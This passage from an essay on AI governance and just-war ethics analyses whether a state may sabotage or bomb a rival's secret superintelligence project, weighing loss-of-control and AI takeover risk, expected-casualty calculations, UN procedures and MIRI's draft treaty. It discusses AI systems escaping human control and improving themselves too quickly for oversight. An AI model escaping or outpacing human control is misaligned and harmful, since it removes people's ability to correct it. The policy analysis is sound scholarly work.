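In arguing for MAIM, *Superintelligence Strategy* treats a rival's hostile use of AI and its loss of control over AI as motives for the same sabotage, but the two dangers raise different moral questions.

B could lose control of its AI without wishing anyone harm, so this danger can't meet Walzer's condition of manifest intent. Luban also excludes threats whose gravity does not come from the target's deliberate acts. He considers a state that lets its factories send deadly pollution across a border. The pollution would kill people just as bombing would, but if that were enough to justify an attack, any heavy emitter of greenhouse gases could become a lawful target.

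McMahan's account fits the danger better, because a person can be responsible for a threat without meaning any harm. An engineer who knowingly builds a system that might kill millions is responsible in much the way a drunk driver is. The staff of B's data centre could therefore be more liable for a possible loss of control than for a planned attack, since they are more likely to understand the technical risk than their government's military plans.

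Everyone has a stake in preventing such a disaster, including people in B and in countries outside the rivalry. They would benefit if A's attack prevented it and might die if the attack started a war. Luban's rule that only the likely victim may attack would restrain nobody in this case, because every state would be a likely victim. Dozens of governments could claim a right to strike B or A.

A's own programme might escape control too. Suppose A and B each run a project with an independent 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 19%. Destroying B's project would reduce that chance to 10%, but so would shutting down A's own, which would neither kill anyone nor risk a war.

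A could object that if it stopped alone, B would have the only superintelligence and could use it to dominate A. That may be true, but this objection rests on a fear of hostile use, so A would need evidence about B's intentions after all.

A also can't simply add the two dangers, because B cannot misuse an AI that it does not control. If B has a 30% chance of losing control of its AI, and a 40% chance of misusing one that it does control, the combined danger is 30% plus 40% of the remaining 70%, or 58%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that lowering the estimate of one risk can raise the estimate of the other. If AI turned out to be unlikely to take over, catastrophic misuse by people could become more likely.

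### If B made the same argument

A can test its reasons for attacking B by swapping the two states' names. A wants to attack because B has a secret site, may have a very strong model, cannot credibly promise restraint and will soon be beyond A's reach. If B could say all this about A, then A must either accept that B would be justified in attacking it or give up the argument.

McMahan applies this test to the American case for invading Iraq. The Bush administration said that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, had recently fought aggressive wars and had made hostile threats. Critics replied that all of this was also true of the United States, yet nobody in the administration would have agreed that Iraq, Iran or North Korea could attack it in self-defence. Beijing could make much the same complaint about unreleased American AI models that Washington makes about secret Chinese projects.

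However, states are not equal in every way that matters. McMahan accepts Luban's point that the moral equality of people does not obviously extend to states. A may therefore rely on a real difference between itself and B, but it must express that difference as a rule that could also count against A.

One difference between A and B may be their type of government. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the view that liberal democracies would be much less likely than other states to abuse a decisive advantage. If so, B has less reason to fear a democratic A than A has to fear an authoritarian B. But this is only a general tendency. McMahan lists interventions by elected American governments that he considers unjust, including those in Guatemala, Chile and Vietnam. Walzer thinks democracies are less likely than dynasties to fight preventive wars, and a democracy that launched one would weaken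 its own claim to be trusted. A state's type of government also gives little assurance that its engineers can control their AI.

A could point instead to its safety record, which is relevant to loss of control but not to hostile use. A more careful developer does pose less danger, but outsiders would need to check the record, and neither state can show them one for a secret project. A could also be safer than B and still be dangerous. If A's project had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and B's had 10%, every other country would have good reason to want both stopped.

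The appeal to past conduct is the best of the three replies, because it concerns what a state has done and applies to any state. It would count heavily against B if B had repeatedly attacked its neighbours. But B has no such history, and if A is the United States, B could point to the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026. McMahan observes that most people in most countries believe that the threats they face are unjust and the threats they pose are just. A's confidence in its own record is therefore weak evidence, unless someone outside the dispute shares it.

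### Five versions of the attack

The cases below vary intent, certainty and casualties one at a time to make the effect of each easier to see. In every case, A has asked B about its site and B has refused to answer. No milder measure would work, and the operation has an even chance of averting whatever harm B's model would do. "Certainty" means how sure A is that its whole picture of B is right. The cases leave out possible retaliation by B until the end.

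| Version | What A believes about B | Certainty | Deaths | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Building a powerful model, with no plan to attack | 77% | None | Probably wrong |
| 2 | Same as version 1 | 100% | None | Probably wrong |
| 3 | Building the model to attack A's power grid | 100% | None | Justified |
| 4 | Same as version 3 | 100% | 40 staff | Justified only if the attack on the grid would kill many people |
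| 5 | Same as version 3 | 77% | 40 staff | Harder to justify than version 4 |

In version 1, A ruins a training run by sabotage. Nobody is hurt, but B loses money and its scientists lose months of work. They have done nothing to make themselves liable, so A would owe them compensation, as society would owe the confined child. A could not pay without admitting the sabotage.

Being certain that the model exists, as in version 2, makes little difference, because it gives A no more reason to expect an attack. A's case is much weaker than the case against the child in McMahan's example, who was not liable even though he was over 99% likely to kill.

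The plan in version 3 changes the judgement. B's leaders are now like the enemy with the written plan, and A's sabotage harms only a project meant for an unjust attack. A could also accept the same rule for itself, since it could avoid being sabotaged by not planning to attack B.

In version 4, A can stop the model only by bombing the building, which kills 40 people. A few of them may know about the plan, but most are probably technicians, cleaners and guards with little or no liability. The strike has an even chance of success, so it can be expected to save more people than it kills only if the attack on the grid threatens more than 80 lives. A long power cut that disabled hospitals might well threaten that many. If B only wanted to cause a brief blackout to win a trade dispute, the strike would be wrong.

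With 77% certainty, as in version 5, the number rises only from 80 to about 104. But A now has a 23% chance of killing 40 people over a plan that never existed. If five governments each acted on evidence this good, on average about one of them would make that mistake. Dipert's *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War* (2006) makes the quality of the evidence central to whether such an attack is moral. McMahan doubts that the evidence will often be good enough, because a state's behaviour depends on many officials with conflicting aims. He suggests looking through last month's newspapers and counting how many predictions about states came true.

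The risk of retaliation changes the calculation much more than the deaths at the site do. If B has nuclear weapons, and the strike in version 5 carries a 5% chance of a war that kills 10 million people, that risk adds 500,000 expected deaths to the 40 at the site. B's plan would then have to threaten about 1.3 million lives for the strike to save more people than it kills, on average. If the attack on the grid would kill 5,000 people, A could justify the 40 deaths but not the risk of war.

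## Speed, secrecy and who may authorise action

Even if A decided that an attack was morally justified, it would still have to explain why it should make that decision alone. Governments in this position usually say that they cannot ask others first, for four reasons:

1. A has only a short time in which to stop B.
2. A debate would warn B, which could then copy its model or disperse its chips.
3. A could prove its case only by exposing its intelligence sources.
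4. B or a friend of B would veto any resolution, so there is no point in proposing one.

If all four are true, A must either act without approval or let B finish.

### Whether there is time to consult

A large AI programme takes much longer than a few months, since construction alone can take up to two years at the biggest sites. If A noticed B's site during construction, it had plenty of time to consult allies and question B. If A stayed silent until the last month, it is partly responsible for the emergency.

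Governments can consult quickly when they want to, even if A has discovered the programme late and B has only a few months to go. President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on a Tuesday in October 1962 and announced a naval quarantine the following Monday. In between, his advisers debated in secret and he sent envoys to brief allies. The Organization of American States endorsed the quarantine the day after his speech.

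The claim that time is short is most convincing if the dangerous stage is very brief. MIRI notes that some people think AI could improve itself too quickly for a rival to notice and respond. A would then have trouble acting in time even alone. The argument works only if A has time to prepare an attack but no time to talk to anyone while preparing it, which would be true of few attacks on a nuclear-armed state.

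However, waiting can make an attack less likely to work. As the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane point out in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), Britain and France had better reason to fear Germany in 1939 than in 1936, but by then it was harder to stop. In the earlier example, A needed to be 40% sure of its case if an attack had a 50% chance of working. If two weeks of consultation lowered that chance to 45%, A would need to be about 44% sure, so a government that was 77% sure could still justify the attack. But if consultation halved the chance to 25%, A would again need to be 80% sure, and the attack would no longer be justified. A therefore has to estimate how fast its chances are falling.

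### The Two Moonshots exercise

An exercise on China and AGI that RAND reported in October 2025 suggests that the feeling of urgency comes from intelligence about a rival's plans and from companies' claims about their own progress. Participants advised the American president in a discussion led by a simulated national security adviser. In the first turn, they received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asked for government support because it had passed a performance threshold that it said amounted to AGI.

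RAND ran this scenario, called Two Moonshots, six times. The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to the first country to reach it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants who worried more about safety were more willing to seek an understanding with China, even if the United States lost some of its lead.

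The evidence is limited. Girven, a member of the RAND team, says the exercises lasted two hours each. The team had run 52 of them, using nine scenarios, for more than 1,400 player hours in total, or about 13 players a session. Six sessions of that size are a small sample. The players also had two hours to respond to a programme with a year to run, which may have made it feel more urgent than it was.

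Still, everyone had the same intelligence about China's timetable and disagreed about urgency because they disagreed about AI. If A's leaders say there is no time for the usual procedures, they may be relying on a contested belief about what B's model will do, and they would be bypassing the officials most likely to question that belief.

### What secrecy rules out

A public debate would certainly warn B, and if B sits on the Security Council it would hear A's case directly. But A can consult another government confidentially without alerting B. In 2007 Israel showed the Bush administration its evidence about the Syrian reactor months before bombing it, and the secret did not leak.

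The risk of a leak rises with the number of people who know. If A briefed 20 officials in allied governments, and each had a 0.5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10%. If it briefed 150, it would be about 53%.

Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how many mistakes the allies would catch. Suppose, as before, that A is 77% sure, and that it would lose 20 by attacking for an even chance of averting a harm of 100. Suppose also that the allies would expose half of all false alarms, and that a leak would halve the attack's chance of success. Catching the false alarms is worth 2.3 to A on average, while the risk of a leak reduces A's expected gain by about 1.9 with 20 officials and about 10 with 150. A should therefore consult the small group but not the large one, and it should be more willing to consult the more harm a mistaken attack would do.

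B might execute anyone it caught helping A, but A can have its evidence checked without naming its sources. Allied analysts could question A's own analysts, compare a source's earlier reports with what later happened, and look for the same information elsewhere. Governments also sometimes decide that disclosure is worth the risk. In 1962 the United States showed the Security Council its aerial photographs of the missile sites in Cuba.

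But disclosure is not enough if the evidence cannot be questioned. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. Much of the evidence came from an Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. German intelligence was handling him, and neither American intelligence nor the Council had been able to question him properly. Keeping A's single source secret would likewise hide the weakest part of A's case.

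### What a certain veto shows

A can find out privately how the Council's fifteen members would vote. If fourteen would support action and only B would oppose it, B's veto would expose a defect in the institution, because B would be judging its own case. If A could not find nine votes, a resolution would fail even without a veto. The United States and Britain were in that position over Iraq in 2003, when they withdrew their resolution for lack of support.

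In their later paper *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane make a strong case against treating the Security Council as the only body that may ever authorise force. The Council failed to stop the mass killing in Rwanda, and its permanent members face few consequences for misusing the veto and are unlikely to give it up. Buchanan and Keohane conclude that states may try to build something better. Their argument gives State A little support, because they are writing about atrocities and the overthrow of democracies, and they consider intervention by one state, or a few powerful ones, very dangerous.

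The veto also has a good reason behind it, even when the vote is fourteen to one. Inis Claude, a scholar of international organisation whom Buchanan and Keohane cite in their 2004 article, compared it to "a fuse in an electrical circuit". He thought it was safer for the Council to be unable to act when great powers are in sharp conflict. If B has nuclear weapons, its veto is a sign that force could start a great-power war, and A would face the same danger if it avoided the vote.

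### "Illegal but legitimate"

If A acted anyway and admitted that it had broken the law, it could still claim that the act was legitimate, as the Independent International Commission on Kosovo said of NATO's unauthorised bombing in 1999. The commission reasoned that NATO's members had exhausted diplomacy and that the bombing had freed most of Kosovo's people from long oppression.

A good general rule can be wrong in a particular case. Most people would excuse someone who broke into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard, but would still want burglary to be illegal.

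Buchanan and Keohane separate two senses of legitimacy that people often confuse. An institution is morally legitimate if it has the right to rule, and sociologically legitimate if people generally believe that it does. The distinction is also useful for a single act such as NATO's bombing campaign, because governments' reactions to the campaign don't settle whether it was right. It had a good deal of support among governments. When Russia asked the Council to condemn it, only three of the fifteen members voted to do so. But in 2000 the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, rejected any right of humanitarian intervention.

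Critics object that any government can use the same excuse, and Russia did cite Kosovo when it annexed Crimea in 2014, although it relied mostly on Kosovo's later separation from Serbia and not on the bombing. Defenders of the commission can correctly reply that a bad argument from Russia does not refute a good one from NATO. But a state that calls its own act legitimate still weakens the rule for everyone, including states with worse judgement or worse motives.

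Kosovo also differs from A's situation in ways that weaken A's justification. The abuses in Kosovo were under way, and refugees and journalists had reported them publicly, whereas B has harmed nobody. NATO's nineteen members had to agree among themselves, but A would act alone. A has also not exhausted diplomacy if it has never asked B about the site. Finally, the commission judged a completed war, while A must decide before it knows the result.

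State A would have a better claim to act if it did so openly, published its reasons, and promised to accept an outside judgement and pay compensation for any mistake. If it used secret sabotage, it could not do any of this without revealing that it was responsible.

### The Council, the Assembly and coalitions

The Security Council can move quickly when its permanent members agree. It condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened, August 2, 1990. But it did not authorise force until November 29, almost four months later, even though Iraq had openly conquered a neighbour. The Council would probably take longer to authorise force based on A's disputed evidence about a computer program.

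If a veto blocks the Council, the General Assembly can take up the matter under Uniting for Peace, a procedure it adopted in 1950. Nine Council members, or a majority of all UN members, can call an emergency session within 24 hours, and no state has a veto. On February 25, 2022, Russia vetoed a Council resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. The Assembly condemned the invasion only five days later, by 141 votes to 5.

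This procedure is fast enough, but the Assembly can only recommend action, and the 1950 resolution mentions armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. B's secret training run is at most a threat to the peace. A would also need two-thirds of the votes cast, or 129 if all 193 members voted. A might still use the Assembly to demand that B explain its site, and B would find a large majority somewhat hard to ignore.

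A coalition of allies can decide in days and keep the matter fairly quiet. Its approval means that someone other than A has examined the evidence, though it does not make an unlawful attack lawful. The value of that review depends on how independent the allies are. If they rely on A for their defence and share its fear of B, they may approve almost anything.

### Paying for mistakes

Buchanan and Keohane's 2004 scheme is meant to make governments more careful by holding them responsible for what they say. Before using preventive force, a state would sign a contract with a diverse group of other states, present its evidence to the Security Council, and agree to let an impartial body investigate afterwards. The state would face penalties if the investigators found that it had misjudged the threat or used too much force. States that had wrongly opposed the action could also be penalised.

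Buchanan and Keohane foresee two ways a powerful state might escape accountability for an attack. It could refuse to pay, so they suggest that, before attacking, it hand over assets, as happened under the 1981 agreements that ended the hostage crisis between the United States and Iran. It could also veto the investigation, so the Security Council would agree beforehand to treat votes on the investigators and their report as procedural, so that no member could veto them.

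A deposit would discourage weak cases. If A had to put up $100 billion and forfeit it all after a false alarm, it would expect to lose $23 billion if it were 77% sure, and $70 billion if it were only 30% sure.

The penalty for wrongly opposing action is less convincing for AI. If B's model gave it the permanent dominance that A fears, nobody could enforce the penalty against B's supporters. An investigation after an attack could also be difficult. American teams could search Iraq after 2003 because the United States had occupied the country, but Iran shut most inspectors out after the attacks of 2025. B would probably shut inspectors out too, and the attack might have destroyed the computers holding the evidence.

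*Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005) argues that Buchanan and Keohane never show why the target is liable to attack for aggression that is expected but has not happened, as any defence of preventive force must. This moral objection is sound as far as it goes. Better procedures would mean fewer mistaken attacks, but they would not make an innocent technician in B's data centre liable to be killed.

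If the Council blocked action, the 2004 scheme would let a state take its case to a coalition of democracies. In their later paper, Buchanan and Keohane became sceptical of such coalitions. Democracies can disguise their own interests as principles, and their leaders answer to their own voters, not to the foreigners they might bomb. China and Russia would probably treat the coalition as a hostile alliance. One well-known proposal would also forbid members to use force against each other, so a coalition with that rule could authorise an attack on a Chinese data centre but not on an American one.

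They prefer arrangements in which a state consents beforehand to intervention on its territory. They designed these to protect fragile democracies from coups, and each government could withdraw its consent. Under a similar agreement on AI, B would accept limits, inspections and penalties before anyone suspected it of cheating.

### A treaty with enforcement agreed in advance

In 2023, Yudkowsky called for a halt to large training runs, enforced by airstrikes if necessary, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. MIRI, which he co-founded, later worked out how a treaty imposing such a halt might operate.

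*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Members would have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored site. At 40% of their capacity, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the limit, so a state could not easily cheat with small groups of chips. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), about 30 models had already used more than ten times the limit by 2025. The United States and China would both have to stop what their leading developers do now.

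Under the draft, a member that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the treaty's Executive Council then calls for an inspection, the member must open the site within 24 hours. Inspectors could arrive about a week after the complaint if the Council decided within a day. Each country would accept up to 20 such inspections a year, far more than the three or seven the Soviet Union and the United States argued over in 1963.

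However, the United States and China would be the Executive Council's first members, and it could order an inspection only if both agreed. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own secret site, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can veto action against itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI used as a model, an inspection instead goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it. Even so, the convention's members went more than 25 years without requesting one.

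*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create a fifteen-member council. The five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats but no veto, and a majority of the council could order an inspection. This would make it easier to catch a great power breaking the treaty, but it also gives one a reason not to join.

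For force, however, both drafts would let a member attack a forbidden project first and face the council's review afterwards. In the MIRI version, that review would also need the agreement of both the United States and China, so either could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified. The other members would promise not to retaliate for an attack that met the treaty's conditions, but a state whose data centre had just been destroyed might break that promise.

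| Way of authorising action | Speed | Whom it binds | If the target is a great power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Days if its members agree, otherwise months | All UN members | A permanent member can veto |
| General Assembly | Days | Nobody, since it only recommends | It has no veto but can ignore the vote |
| Coalition | Days | Its own members | It has no say and no duty to accept the decision |
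| Buchanan and Keohane's 2004 scheme | Probably weeks or more | States that sign the contract | Others can bypass its veto but may struggle to investigate |
| MIRI's draft | About a week to an inspection | Its members | The United States and China can each block an inspection |

### States that never sign

A treaty of this kind would fail if a capable state stayed outside and kept building. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it before testing a bomb.

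MIRI would begin with incentives and pressure. Members would share supervised computing power for useful work, while states outside would lose access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Nearly all such chips depend on a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. If those countries and China all took part, an outsider would find it almost impossible to make chips, and its existing ones would wear out and become obsolete. Members would escalate only if the outsider still moved towards superintelligence, first with sanctions, then with cyberattacks, and finally by seizing or destroying its hardware.

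This plan works best against a state with few chips, which is also the state that members would least need to bomb. If China refused to join, the members would face a nuclear power with its own chip industry, and attacking it would be about as dangerous as an attack by A alone. China would also keep its protection under the UN Charter.

Members would still have a better moral claim than A, because they would have published the rule in advance and stopped their own dangerous projects. A non-member state could avoid attack by observing the same limit. A, by contrast, wants to stop B while continuing to race. The members' claim would be weaker if non-members had no real influence over the limit, and under MIRI's draft two governments could set it for the rest of the world.

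Leaving the agreement would also be hard. A state would have to give 12 months' notice, surrender or disable its large groups of chips, and accept that members might still attack it if it later pursued superintelligence. These terms discourage states from withdrawing to evade the rules, but a cautious government might decide it was safer never to sign.

### Diplomacy in 2026

The United States and China are far from any such treaty, but they have started talking. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to official talks on AI during Trump's visit to China in May. At a second summit, in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and planned a dialogue for November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

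In Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), US treasury secretary Scott Bessent described the US-China channel as a way for each side to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. But the Greek news site InfoCom noted in September that the White House had not said when the channel would open, what each side would have to tell the other, or which incidents would justify using it. A suspicious building might therefore not qualify as an incident.

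Trump also set limits, telling reporters after the September summit that the United States would not slow down and that a country in the lead has no reason to open up to its rival. He put the American lead at a year or more, somewhat longer than most recent estimates. Daley explains why a leader might think this way. Two states that expect to stay fairly close both benefit from warning each other about large training runs, but a state that expects its lead to become permanent would give up some of its advantage by doing so.

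Daley's proposal is more modest than MIRI's. Developers could continue to train large models, but they would have to declare each training run, and the two governments would agree beforehand what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. That would help with A's problem, because A could treat an undeclared run as a violation without proving what B meant to do with the model. The 2026 agreements do not require such declarations.

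Wider agreement is even less advanced. In November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework on AI within a year. The same month, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but had not put this in writing. Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

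A one-year deadline is demanding but not absurd. After about five years of talks, negotiators finished the 1963 test-ban treaty in under two weeks once both governments had decided to leave out underground tests. Meeting Guterres's deadline would still be too late for a government whose rival was a few months from finishing a secret model. That government could use the new American-Chinese channel, or one like it, to ask about the site, but its rival would not have to answer.
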